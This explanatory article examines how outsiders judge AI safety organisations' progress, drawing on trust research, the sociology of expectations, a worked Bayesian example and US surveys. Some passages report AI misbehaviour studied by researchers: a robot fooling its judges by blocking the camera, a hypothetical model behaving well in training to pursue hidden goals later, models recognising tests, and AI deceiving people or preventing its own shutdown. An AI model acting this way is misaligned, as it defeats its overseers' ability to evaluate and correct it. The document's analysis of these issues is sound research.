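# How the public judges the progress of AI safety organisations, and how communications shape what it expects

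## What AI safety organisations do and what outsiders can see

An AI safety organisation is a body that says it works to reduce severe risks from artificial intelligence (AI). Some are research institutes or campaign groups, some belong to governments, and some are teams inside the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The general public cannot check their technical work, and neither can most of the journalists, donors and legislators who report on it, fund it or write laws about it. These outsiders judge mostly from announcements, sums of money, headlines and the standing of the people involved.

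### Existential risk and alignment

Many of these organisations are concerned with existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research institute, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

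One much-discussed route to such an outcome is loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to produce, defines this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity.

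Alignment, the technical problem behind the second of these conditions, means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Bengio and colleagues describe a small experiment in which alignment failed. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Bengio and colleagues call alignment in general an open scientific problem.

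Alignment is also distinct from control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that an aligned system stays controllable, but developers might keep an unaligned one under control with enough safeguards. An organisation can therefore truthfully report better safeguards while alignment remains unsolved.

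### The kinds of organisation

*A genealogy of AI safety* maps about 115 organisations. They differ a good deal in how much of their work reaches the public.

Research institutes write mainly for other researchers. The Center for AI Safety publishes technical papers, but its best-known work is the 2023 statement, which takes about ten seconds to read. Campaign groups mainly address outsiders. PauseAI, which wants governments to pause AI development, directs nearly all its work at them, through protests, talks with decision-makers and public outreach.

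Independent evaluators test AI systems built by others. METR, an American non-profit, estimates how long a task a system can complete by itself, among other things. The results appear in technical reports, but a newspaper reader is likely to see only one chart or number from them. The UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, does similar testing. For example, it has measured how well two commercial models handled the steps a system would need to copy itself to new computers. It also gives research grants and provides the secretariat for the report by Bengio and colleagues. Outsiders mostly see its work through government announcements and published reports.

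Funders pay for much of the rest. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, makes grants to AI safety groups, and outsiders see the size of the grant, usually long before there are any results. Even the sums are uncertain. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give money in the field, warns that its numbers are often best guesses from public information.

AI companies also have safety teams, such as the alignment researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. These teams train models to refuse dangerous requests, test them before release and publish some of their research. The public sees the product and the company's own account of how safe it is. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 setting out how they plan to manage risks from more capable models. They also note that developers know which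 safety problems arose during development and how models performed on internal tests, but don't disclose much of this. In this respect, the teams closest to the most powerful systems are the hardest for outsiders to judge.

*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026), a survey of 2,187 US registered voters in March 2026, found that 74% had heard of OpenAI and 47% of Anthropic. The survey asked about ten technology companies and one invented one, but no safety non-profits or government institutes, so it doesn't show how many people have heard of METR or the UK institute. Voters who have heard of OpenAI also may not know that it employs safety researchers.

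Specialists also have trouble getting an overview of the field. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), an attempt to list every organisation with its staff and spending, took several weeks, relied almost entirely on public information, and includes some estimated figures. The work itself may also surprise outsiders who associate "AI safety" with extinction. According to the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the largest share of staff at technical organisations work on empirical topics such as the alignment of language models, robustness, and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). This work may well be relevant to severe risks, but Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing research directions will suffice as systems become more capable.

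### Working on it, advancing, on track

Outsiders can hold three different beliefs about this activity: that someone is working on the problem, that the work is advancing, and that the work is on track, meaning that it is likely to solve the problem before the problem causes a catastrophe.

Staff and a budget are enough to justify the belief that someone is working on AI safety, but the belief that the work is advancing needs results. Results alone do not show whether the work is on track, because that depends on how much of the problem remains and how fast AI capabilities are growing. A progress claim, meaning a public statement that research, funding or policy has brought the problem closer to a solution, can therefore be accurate and still leave open whether the work is on track. Bengio and colleagues write that "progress is being made" in risk management, but their conclusion calls current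 techniques "improving but insufficient". A reader who saw only the first phrase would think the situation was better than they describe.

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an example from his own experience in a 2023 essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at almost any mental task). From a distance, he wrote, the field seems to have plenty of people, because everyone on one's social media timeline is worrying about AI risk and a well-funded network of charities has made it their main issue. He used to think so too, but after seeing the work up close he concluded that far fewer people were doing it and that the research was "very much not on track". Funded organisations were working on the problem, as he had believed, but he had wrongly taken this to mean that enough was being done.

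This is false reassurance, the belief that a risk is under control because somebody is visibly working on it. Aschenbrenner's essay shows that an attentive person can make this mistake. But it is one man's recollection, written to argue for more effort, and the field has grown since. It cannot show how common the mistake is among the public.

### Why progress is hard to show

Success in this field would mean that a catastrophe does not happen. A year without a disaster is consistent with safety work having prevented one, but it is equally consistent with AI systems having been too weak to cause one, or with luck. Nobody can compare this world with one that has no AI safety organisations, in the way that doctors compare vaccinated people with unvaccinated ones.

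Researchers therefore study warning signs in AI models instead. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 recent studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. Three of them independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. The group judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence, not a probability. No study scored high on the third criterion, and the group adds that responsible research may never do so for the most dangerous properties. The most realistic test of whether a system would escape is one in which it could actually escape. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, so the judgement may already be out of date for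 newer ones, but testing those realistically poses the same difficulty. If researchers cannot stage the danger realistically, they will also struggle to show that they have removed it.

Researchers do not agree on how to measure progress in AI safety either. Engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model may therefore score better on a test because it has recognised the test.

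Many benchmarks (standard tests with a score) are labelled as safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether models that rank high on general capability also rank high on these benchmarks. They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general abilities, such as mathematics and reasoning, and extracted the single dimension along which the models differed most. This dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as a measure of general capability. Its rank correlation with MT-Bench, a test of how well a model's answers match human preferences that researchers have used to measure alignment, was 78.7%, higher than the average correlation of 67.5% among the ability tests themselves.

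A company could thus raise its "alignment" score by training a bigger model. Critics use "safety-washing" to mean presenting ordinary or commercial work as a reduction of severe risk, and Ren and colleagues apply the term to this kind of case, misrepresenting an improvement in capability as an advance in safety. Their figures come from models that are now well out of date. Matching human preferences is also only a small part of what alignment researchers care about, and a low correlation with capability would not by itself make a benchmark good. Still, an outsider who reads that a new model is the company's best aligned yet cannot tell from the score whether it reflects an improvement in capability or in safety.

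Finally, experts disagree about how hard the problem is, and some doubt that there is much of a problem. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers. Their answers clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, and 35% thought we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, so the percentages are uncertain. The disagreement itself is not in doubt, since Bengio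 and colleagues describe the same range of opinion, from experts who find extinction plausible to experts who find such outcomes implausible.

Any estimate of how much of the problem researchers have solved depends on a view of how large the problem is, so this disagreement about its size affects every judgement of progress. Outsiders cannot resolve it by looking at the work, so they have to rely on epistemic trust, which means taking an expert's word because one thinks the expert is competent, honest and well-meaning. A strategy change, meaning a publicly visible change in what an organisation works on or has committed itself to, strains that trust. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute made such a change when it turned from research towards campaigning, and Anthropic did when it dropped a promise to pause.

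### Three audiences and a missing question

The evidence on outsiders comes from three audiences, and findings about one may not apply to another. The general public mostly encounters AI safety in passing, and researchers study this audience with national polls. Policymakers and journalists encounter the subject through their work and pass on their conclusions in laws or news. Researchers have surveyed some of them separately. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), for example, draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023. Donors and interested followers seek the subject out, read what the organisations write and go to their events. Evidence on them tends to come from online forums and small, self-selected groups, such as the audience at the Harvard University event studied in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

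That study also compares how different groups answered the same question. In a national poll in July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction. Among 273 Harvard undergraduates who answered in 2024, about 40% agreed. The surveys also differed in date and setting, so the gap can't be attributed to population alone, but it is a reason not to generalise about "the public" from whichever group was easiest to survey.

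Pollsters have measured awareness, concern and trust many times. In *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the Existential Risk Observatory reports on surveys of about 300 Americans each, who were asked to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who mentioned AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 34% in 2026, though the group calls its method rough. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI in August 2026. The Future of Life Institute found, in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, that 69% of US adults put AI researchers and international bodies among the sources they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. The institute campaigns for such regulation, so the wording of its questions is worth checking. GovAI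 warns in *What does the public think about AI* that results in this area depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question.

Hardly anyone has asked the public whether the organisations working on the risk are on track to deal with it. CBS News (2026), in *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, came fairly close, since its question asked for a forecast of success. But the question was about government policy, and using AI "appropriately" covers much that is unrelated to catastrophe. Answers to other questions, about trust or worry, don't show whether people expect these organisations to succeed. Someone may trust AI researchers completely and still expect them to fail. People who worry about AI every day may be thinking mainly of their jobs, and may assume that experts have the risk of extinction under control.

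## How people judge experts whose work they cannot check

People who cannot tell whether a claim is true can still decide whether to believe the person making it. Psychologists and sociologists have several theories of how people decide this. Most of these theories come from research on nuclear power, medicine, food and weapons, so applying them to AI safety organisations takes some guesswork.

### Competence, integrity and benevolence

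Aristotle thought that a persuasive speaker needed practical intelligence, a virtuous character and good will. In 1995 the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed that trust between people at work depends on three very similar qualities: ability, integrity and benevolence. In *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (2015), Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme tested whether readers judge scientists by the same qualities. They showed 237 people, mostly young and well-educated Germans, an invented blog post in which a scientist described his research on a drug meant to improve mental performance. The readers then rated him on 18 pairs of opposites, such as "honest" and "dishonest". Their ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers named expertise, integrity and benevolence, and a second study with 345 students produced the same three.

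In an AI safety organisation, expertise would mean that the researchers understand the systems they study. Integrity would include publishing results that embarrass them, and benevolence would mean wanting to protect the public rather than, say, to help a parent company sell its product. Outsiders can form a view on each of these without reading a technical paper, for example from a researcher's university post or from who funds the organisation.

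One objection is that people may not judge these qualities separately, and the researchers' own data give it some support. In the second study, ratings of integrity and benevolence correlated at 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two always moved together. In a third study, 137 people read short descriptions of six possible authors. One description, meant to show low integrity, was of a neurologist who had reportedly withheld findings that contradicted his earlier work. Another, meant to show low benevolence, was of a neurologist accused of releasing a drug for profit without adequate research into its side effects. Readers gave the two men almost the same score for integrity, 2.40 and 2.41 out of 7. Hendriks and colleagues answer that each description mentioned only one quality, so readers had to guess the others. They suggest that an honest scientist who cared only about his own reputation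 would get more mixed ratings.

The third study also showed that doubts about an expert's honesty lowered ratings of their competence. The neurologist who withheld findings scored 4.75 for expertise, while one who belonged to an open-science initiative scored 5.90, although both had a doctorate and a university research post. Doubts about competence had much less effect on ratings of integrity. A medical student three semesters into his course scored 4.62 for integrity, compared with 4.99 for an internationally recognised professor. An AI safety organisation caught hiding a bad result might therefore seem less competent, even though its staff know as much as before.

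All of these ratings describe the expert and leave out how hard the task is.

### Trust in place of knowledge

In *Perception of Hazards* (2000), Siegrist and Cvetkovich argued that people who know little about a hazard judge how dangerous it is by how much they trust the authorities that manage it. They asked 91 participants to rate the risks and benefits of 25 technologies and activities, how much they knew about each, and how much they trusted the authorities managing it. Greater trust correlated with lower judged risk for hazards the participants knew little about, but there was no significant correlation for hazards they knew well.

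Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) repeated the study in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, with 1,070 participants and 33 risks, and did not reproduce the finding. They had registered their main analysis in advance. People who trusted the authorities again rated risks lower, but the link was slightly stronger among people who felt they knew more (a standardised effect of −0.18) than among those who felt they knew less (−0.15). Pauer and colleagues think the original result may have been a fluke of a small student sample, or that the internet may have changed how people judge risks. If the original finding were right, it should apply strongly to AI, since few people understand how the most capable systems work.

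The researchers also examined an alternative explanation, which they had not registered in the same way, that people rely on trust when they feel they have too little control over a risk. The data gave this some support, but only for risks that people often encountered in their own lives. AI was not among the 33 risks, and nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so applying this explanation to AI would be a stretch.

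In both studies, people who had more trust in a technology's managers tended to judge its risks as lower. This does not show that trust reduces worry, because people who already think a technology is safe may trust its managers for that reason. Siegrist (2021) concludes in *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of the field, that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group of people, and that most studies are surveys, which provide little evidence about causes.

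The authorities in these studies regulate or manage the hazard, whereas many AI safety organisations only warn about it. Someone who trusts a company's safety team may conclude that its AI is safe, but someone who trusts PauseAI should conclude the opposite. The preprint *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) similarly argues that trust in AI companies, regulators and scientific experts is not interchangeable. A poll finding that people "trust AI experts" therefore doesn't show whether they feel reassured.

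### Losing trust and gaining it

*Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) argued that trust takes a long time to build and that a single mistake can destroy it. Slovic and his colleagues had given people 45 statements about how managers ran a nuclear power plant and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) re-analysed the answers on a scale from −7 to +7. On average, bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points and good news raised it by 3.07.

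Slovic thought trust was easier to lose than to gain partly because bad events, such as accidents and lies, are specific and easy to notice, while good performance is vague. He asked how many positive events there are in one day of running a nuclear plant safely. AI safety organisations have much the same problem.

Eiser and White doubt that this is a general rule. They argue that if one failure were enough to destroy trust, there would be none left by now. They suspected that bad news did so much damage in the original study because people already disliked nuclear power. To check, they told participants about six good and six bad events, set either in the nuclear industry or in the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively. Bad news affected trust more than good news did in the nuclear industry, but the reverse was true for drug companies. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and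 colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, also found that earlier attitudes persist, with people who initially distrusted an industry showing less trust than others after both good and bad news.

How much a setback hurts an AI safety organisation may depend on its existing reputation. Most people have probably never heard of many of these organisations, and might judge them by what they think of scientists, charities or technology companies in general. A university institute and a company safety team could therefore get quite different reactions to the same bad news.

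Some kinds of good news also raise trust more than others. When Eiser and White compared single events with general policies in the nuclear industry, good policies raised trust about twice as much as good events (1.69 against 0.83 on a scale up to 3). A policy covers many future occasions, so people can learn more from it about how an organisation will behave. In the original study, one of the most effective pieces of good news was that a local board had the authority to close the plant. By the same reasoning, a company might gain more trust from a binding safety rule than from a good test result, and it would then have more to lose by dropping the rule.

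People also judge experts by their record of right and wrong calls. The psychologists Eiser and White borrow four categories from research on perception: a hit (a correct warning), an all-clear (a correct reassurance), a miss and a false alarm. Their paper *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers* (2006) tested how such calls change trust. Outsiders can only use a record like this if they learn how things turned out, which they can't do with warnings of extinction. If nobody acts on a correct warning, no one will be left to credit the organisation. If people do act on it and prevent the disaster, the warning will look like a false alarm.

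### Promises and the people who believe them

The sociology of expectations is the study of how promises affect a field of research. Harro van Lente, a Dutch sociologist of technology, described in his 1993 thesis *Promising Technology* how researchers win funding by promising that a new technology will do something useful. They are then required to deliver what they had originally only said was possible. Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente developed the idea in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), arguing that expectations help bring about the future they describe by attracting the people and money it needs. Expectations can also end in disappointment, which may damage a whole field.

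An AI safety institute that applies for a grant has to argue that its approach could work. If it gets the grant, outsiders may count the argument and the money as two separate signs that the approach is good, even though the funder may have had little evidence beyond the argument. The institute also finds it harder to change its mind, because it raised money and hired people to carry out its original plan.

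It is hard to prove that the promise attracted the money. Much of the evidence for the theory consists of case histories, and the same technologies might have been funded because they were good or because a rival country was working on them. AI safety is also unusual, since people in the field often ask for money or effort by saying that things are going badly, as Aschenbrenner did.

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie divided people into three groups by their distance from the technical work. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how uncertain the figures were. People who supported the missile programme but had not produced the figures had few doubts. Opponents of the programme, and people committed to rival weapons, had many. MacKenzie called the dip in doubt among the middle group the "certainty trough".

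In AI safety, the people with the fewest doubts about the work might be donors, press officers and enthusiastic followers. Aschenbrenner was in a similar position before he saw the work up close. A journalist who talks to a press officer instead of a researcher might also come away with too few doubts.

Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist who spent years among climate modellers, questioned the first part of the curve in a 2005 article. She argued that some modellers were so involved with their models that they lost sight of the weaknesses, and that scientists who worked mainly with observations could be more critical. AI researchers may overlook weaknesses in their own methods in the same way. It is also unclear whether enthusiasm for AI safety makes people confident about its progress. Supporters of a missile programme had reasons to believe that the missiles worked, but people often support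 AI safety because they think the danger is great and the effort too small.

### When safety work makes a system look safer than it is

Outsiders can also become too confident for reasons other than trust. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, argue that alignment work can itself create a "false sense of security", both in society at large and among the executives and regulators who decide whether to release an AI system. This differs slightly from the false reassurance in Aschenbrenner's essay, which came from seeing that people were at work, because here observers read too much into a visible result of the work.

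Training can make an AI system look aligned when it isn't. Guest and colleagues give the example of a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so the people judging it thought it had succeeded. A more capable system might deliberately behave well during training in order to pursue other goals after release. In 2023 they called this hypothetical, because systems at the time did not seem capable of it. Bengio and colleagues report that systems can recognise tests, which makes the worry less remote than it was, although recognising a test is a long way from forming such a plan.

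The second is that a method works on today's systems but fails on more capable ones. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, behaved alarmingly with some users in early 2023. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have made it behave better with an existing method, training on human ratings of its answers, but that the company's failure to do so may have been good for the world. The method might not work on future systems, but a polite chatbot could have convinced people that the problem was solved. Instead, the episode made more people aware of alignment and did little harm.

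The third is safety-washing, which is easy to do because some methods make a system both safer and more useful. A company can use it to improve its reputation or avoid regulation, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell how large the risk is.

Guest and colleagues argue this without measuring how people react to visible improvements. People might well react the other way, because some readers will first learn of a dangerous fault when a company announces that it has fixed it. The Bing example also seems to give developers a reason to leave small problems unfixed. Guest and colleagues do not recommend this, and they consider alignment work very valuable overall. They propose that researchers say whether they expect a method to work on more capable systems, that outside experts publish assessments of companies' claims, and that developers be able to withdraw or restrict a system after its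 release. The first proposal would add only a sentence or two to an announcement.

### An invented example

An announcement should change someone's mind less if the organisation would probably have made it even when the work was going badly.

Anna and Ben each think there is a 30% chance that the work on AI safety is on track. An organisation then announces an encouraging result. Both think there was a 90% chance of such an announcement if the work is on track. Anna believes organisations announce good news fairly often whatever happens, so she puts the chance at 60% if the work is not on track. Ben puts it at 20%.

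Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives Anna's new belief:

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 39%

For Ben, 0.2 replaces 0.6, and the result is 0.27 ÷ 0.41, or about 66%.

Later the organisation reverses its strategy. Both think a reversal is four times as likely if the work is not on track, so they divide their odds that it is on track by four.

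| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 30% | 30% |
| After the announcement | 39% | 66% |
| After the reversal | 14% | 33% |
| Fall | 25 points | 33 points |

Ben's belief falls further because the announcement had raised it further. He ends slightly more hopeful than he started because he still thinks the announcement was strong evidence. If he adopted Anna's view of announcements, he would also end at 14%, down 52 points from his peak.

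Anna's belief rises by 9 points and then falls by 25, which resembles the pattern Slovic described. The fall is larger because she thinks a reversal reveals more than an announcement does, not because she is biased towards bad news. People in a study who react more strongly to bad news may be reasoning the same way, so their reaction alone doesn't show that they are being unreasonable.

Anna and Ben disagree about how often organisations announce good news when the work is going badly. Outsiders are badly placed to estimate this because they would need to know about the failures, which organisations have less reason to publicise. An organisation that needs to attract money may also announce whatever good news it can find. In that case Anna is closer to the truth, but Ben could not learn this from the announcement itself.

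The factor of four may also be wrong. A good research group gives up an approach that isn't working, so a reversal may be a sign of good judgement. If a reversal were equally likely whether or not the work was on track, neither Anna nor Ben should change their mind because of it. The calculation also treats the announcement and the reversal as separate pieces of evidence. If the organisation were withdrawing the result it had announced, they should mostly undo the revision they made after the announcement.

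Above all, the example leaves out anger. Suppose Ben gave the organisation money because of a promise that the reversal breaks. He may then feel that it deceived him, and so judge its character as well as update his view of its work. If that leads him to decide that the organisation would announce success whether or not it had any, he will learn nothing from its next announcement and will have good reason to ignore it. But he could resent the broken promise just as much if he thought the work was as likely to succeed as before.

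## Surveys: what the public knows, fears and whom it trusts

Surveys suggest that few Americans know of an AI safety organisation and have an opinion about its chances, as Anna and Ben did in the invented example. Pollsters have often asked Americans how much they fear AI and whom they trust to manage it, and the answers are fairly consistent. Most surveys do not mention AI safety organisations, so what people expect from them is harder to find out. The main surveys all covered the United States, so opinion elsewhere may differ.

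### Who has heard of the risk

The Existential Risk Observatory asks Americans to name three possible causes of human extinction. It counts anyone who names AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk from AI, but treats "technology" as too vague to count. Otto reported for the group that 7% were aware in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the fourth survey. The group's figure for 2026, from a later survey, is 34%.

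The group recruits participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. A sample of about 300 has a margin of error of roughly three to five points. The rise from 12% to 15% may therefore be chance, but the rise from 7% to 24% is too large to be. Otto admits that some participants contradict themselves or don't take every question seriously, and puts little weight on the 24% by itself. The trend is better evidence, because careless answers were presumably about as common in the earlier waves.

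The measure may also not distinguish people who are reassured about AI risk from people who are unaware of it, which is a more awkward flaw for anyone studying false reassurance. Someone who has read a good deal about the risk but believes researchers will deal with it might list nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid instead of AI, and the Observatory would count them as unaware.

Questions that mention the risk produce higher figures. The Future of Life Institute cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 37% of adults were concerned that AI could end the human race.

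People may also know of the risk without knowing of anyone who works on it. The voter survey of March 2026 covered only companies, but an older survey gives some idea of how people respond to less familiar bodies. In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 adults how much confidence they had in various organisations to manage AI in the public's interest (*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). They included a short description of the organisations that few people would know. Even so, about one in five answered "don't know" for bodies such as the Partnership on AI, whose members discuss the effects of the technology. Many of the others may have based their answer on the description they had just been given.

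### What people are afraid of

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one. Most (63%) thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% thought too slowly.

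People are less worried for themselves than for society. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. Asked to rate how risky AI would be on a five-point scale, 49% chose one of the top two points for society, but only 24% did so for themselves. Few people thinking of extinction would rate the two risks differently, so many respondents probably had more ordinary harms in mind. In Pew's survey, for example, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure.

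Answers to direct questions about extinction vary greatly depending on the question. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked their 2018 respondents what would follow if machines could do almost every economically relevant task better than the typical person. In response, 12% chose "extremely bad", an answer that included possible human extinction, and another 22% thought the result would be bad on balance.

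The polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a much larger number from this survey, with 66% rating the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, meaning systems that far exceed the best people at almost all mental tasks. But people can consider extinction a good reason not to build something even if they think it unlikely.

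The share was 79% among the people who scored highest on the firm's quiz about what AI can already do and 48% among those who scored lowest. The quiz counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and take steps to prevent its own shutdown, so people who had heard warnings about AI would have scored higher for that reason alone. The gap therefore doesn't show that learning about AI makes people more afraid of it.

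### Whom people trust

Most Americans have little confidence in the two groups with the most power over AI. In Pew's survey, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62%. Distrust of the government on AI rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The change of president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump between the two surveys probably explains more of these shifts than anything regulators did about AI. A government safety institute could therefore gain or lose trust after an election without any change in its research.

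The public has more trust in experts outside politics and business. Morning Consult polled 1,501 U.S. adults in late May 2026 for the Washington AI Network, a forum on AI policy. Its *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, compared with 36% for Congress. Only 13% trusted the heads of AI companies "a lot", and 34% did not trust them at all. *AI Governance*, a report by the American non-profit Fathom on its own survey, found that respondents trusted independent experts and non-profits most to ensure guardrails on AI, ahead of technology companies, federal agencies and elected officials.

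The Future of Life Institute's respondents had similar preferences. They put international scientific organisations first when choosing who should decide how to develop advanced AI, with national regulators close behind and technology companies fourth. Their most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety included AI researchers at universities and non-profits. But about one in five trusted nobody, rising to 30% among those very concerned about AI's long-term effects.

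The respondents who knew least about AI's abilities, 15% of the sample, most often wanted the technology companies to decide. A company's announcement that its system is safe might reassure this group more easily than the rest of the public.

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, came closer to asking about actual control of AI. In March and April 2025, they surveyed a panel of 2,000 adults run by RAND, the American research organisation where they work. When asked how important it was for a responsible entity, "such as the U.S. government or a non-profit organization", to oversee the most capable systems, 78% chose 6 or more on a ten-point scale. The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, but did not offer non-profits as an answer.

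The most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat it as giving no opinion, but some respondents may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list. Among those who chose from the list, more than half picked a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. This preference may be fragile, since Fathom found that support for international coordination on advanced AI dropped sharply once the question made clear that the United States would give up some control.

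The closest thing to an AI safety organisation in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey was OpenAI, which the survey gave as an example of a non-profit. OpenAI was then a charity under US tax law. In March 2019 it announced that it was becoming a "capped-profit" company to attract investment, and in October 2025 its business became a for-profit public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit foundation. By February 2026, 44% of adults told Pew that they used its chatbot, ChatGPT. The 2018 answers therefore can't be taken as the public's view of OpenAI today.

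In the same survey, people had more confidence in "tech companies" as a category than in any of the large companies that Zhang and Dafoe named. If the same is true of non-profits, answers to a question about "AI researchers at non-profits" will overstate how much people would trust a particular group. Zhang and Dafoe also found no link between trusting an institution and supporting the development of AI, although earlier studies had found such links for genetically modified food and nanotechnology. This is a reason to doubt that trust in experts makes people relaxed about AI, but Zhang and Dafoe had not planned the analysis in advance, and supporting AI is not the same as feeling safe about it.

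| Survey | What people judged | Closest option to an AI safety organisation | Result for that option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, June 2018 | Confidence to develop AI | A non-profit (OpenAI) | Slightly below university researchers, at 50% |
| Sargent and colleagues, March–April 2025 | Whom they would trust most to run advanced AI | None | None |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Trust for guidance on AI safety | AI researchers at non-profits | Among the more trusted sources |
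| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Confidence to regulate AI or develop it responsibly | None | None |
| Washington AI Network, May 2026 | Trust to make decisions about AI | Independent scientists | 54% "a lot" or "some" |
| Fathom, after autumn 2025 | Trust to ensure guardrails | Non-profits | Most trusted, with independent experts |

Several of the sponsors have a stake in the answers. The Future of Life Institute released its survey alongside an open letter that called on AI labs to stop pursuing superintelligence, according to *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025). Before answering, respondents read that critics "warn of extreme risks", but they also read about the benefits that supporters expect. In the institute's later survey of 1,004 likely voters, *New Poll* (2026), people chose between opposing statements, and the results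 of this method depend heavily on how fairly the sponsor words each side.

Fathom takes no money from companies, but it wants to design how society governs AI, so a finding that the public trusts non-profits suits it. The Washington AI Network published its poll on the day of a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds AI safety work through Coefficient Giving, helped pay for the 2018 survey. Despite their different interests, a campaign group and a forum with AI companies among its sponsors both found that people trust scientists more than company executives, which makes that result fairly credible.

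### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

The richest evidence on what people think will happen comes from those who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, first found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Agreement was 70% in the July 2023 voter poll, which shows how much results can vary between surveys of the same statement.

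For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities then recruited 1,101 new participants through Prolific and asked them to explain their answers. Of these, 342 disagreed with the statement. Researchers sorted their comments by theme, and a comment could have more than one theme. The published percentages are shares of those 342 people, but one reader of the article took them for shares of the whole public, and its author corrected him. The last column therefore gives each group as a share of all 1,101 participants.

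| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 who disagreed | Share of all 1,101 |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% | 7% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% | 7% |
| AI will be under our control | 9% | 3% |
| AI has benefits | 9% | 3% |
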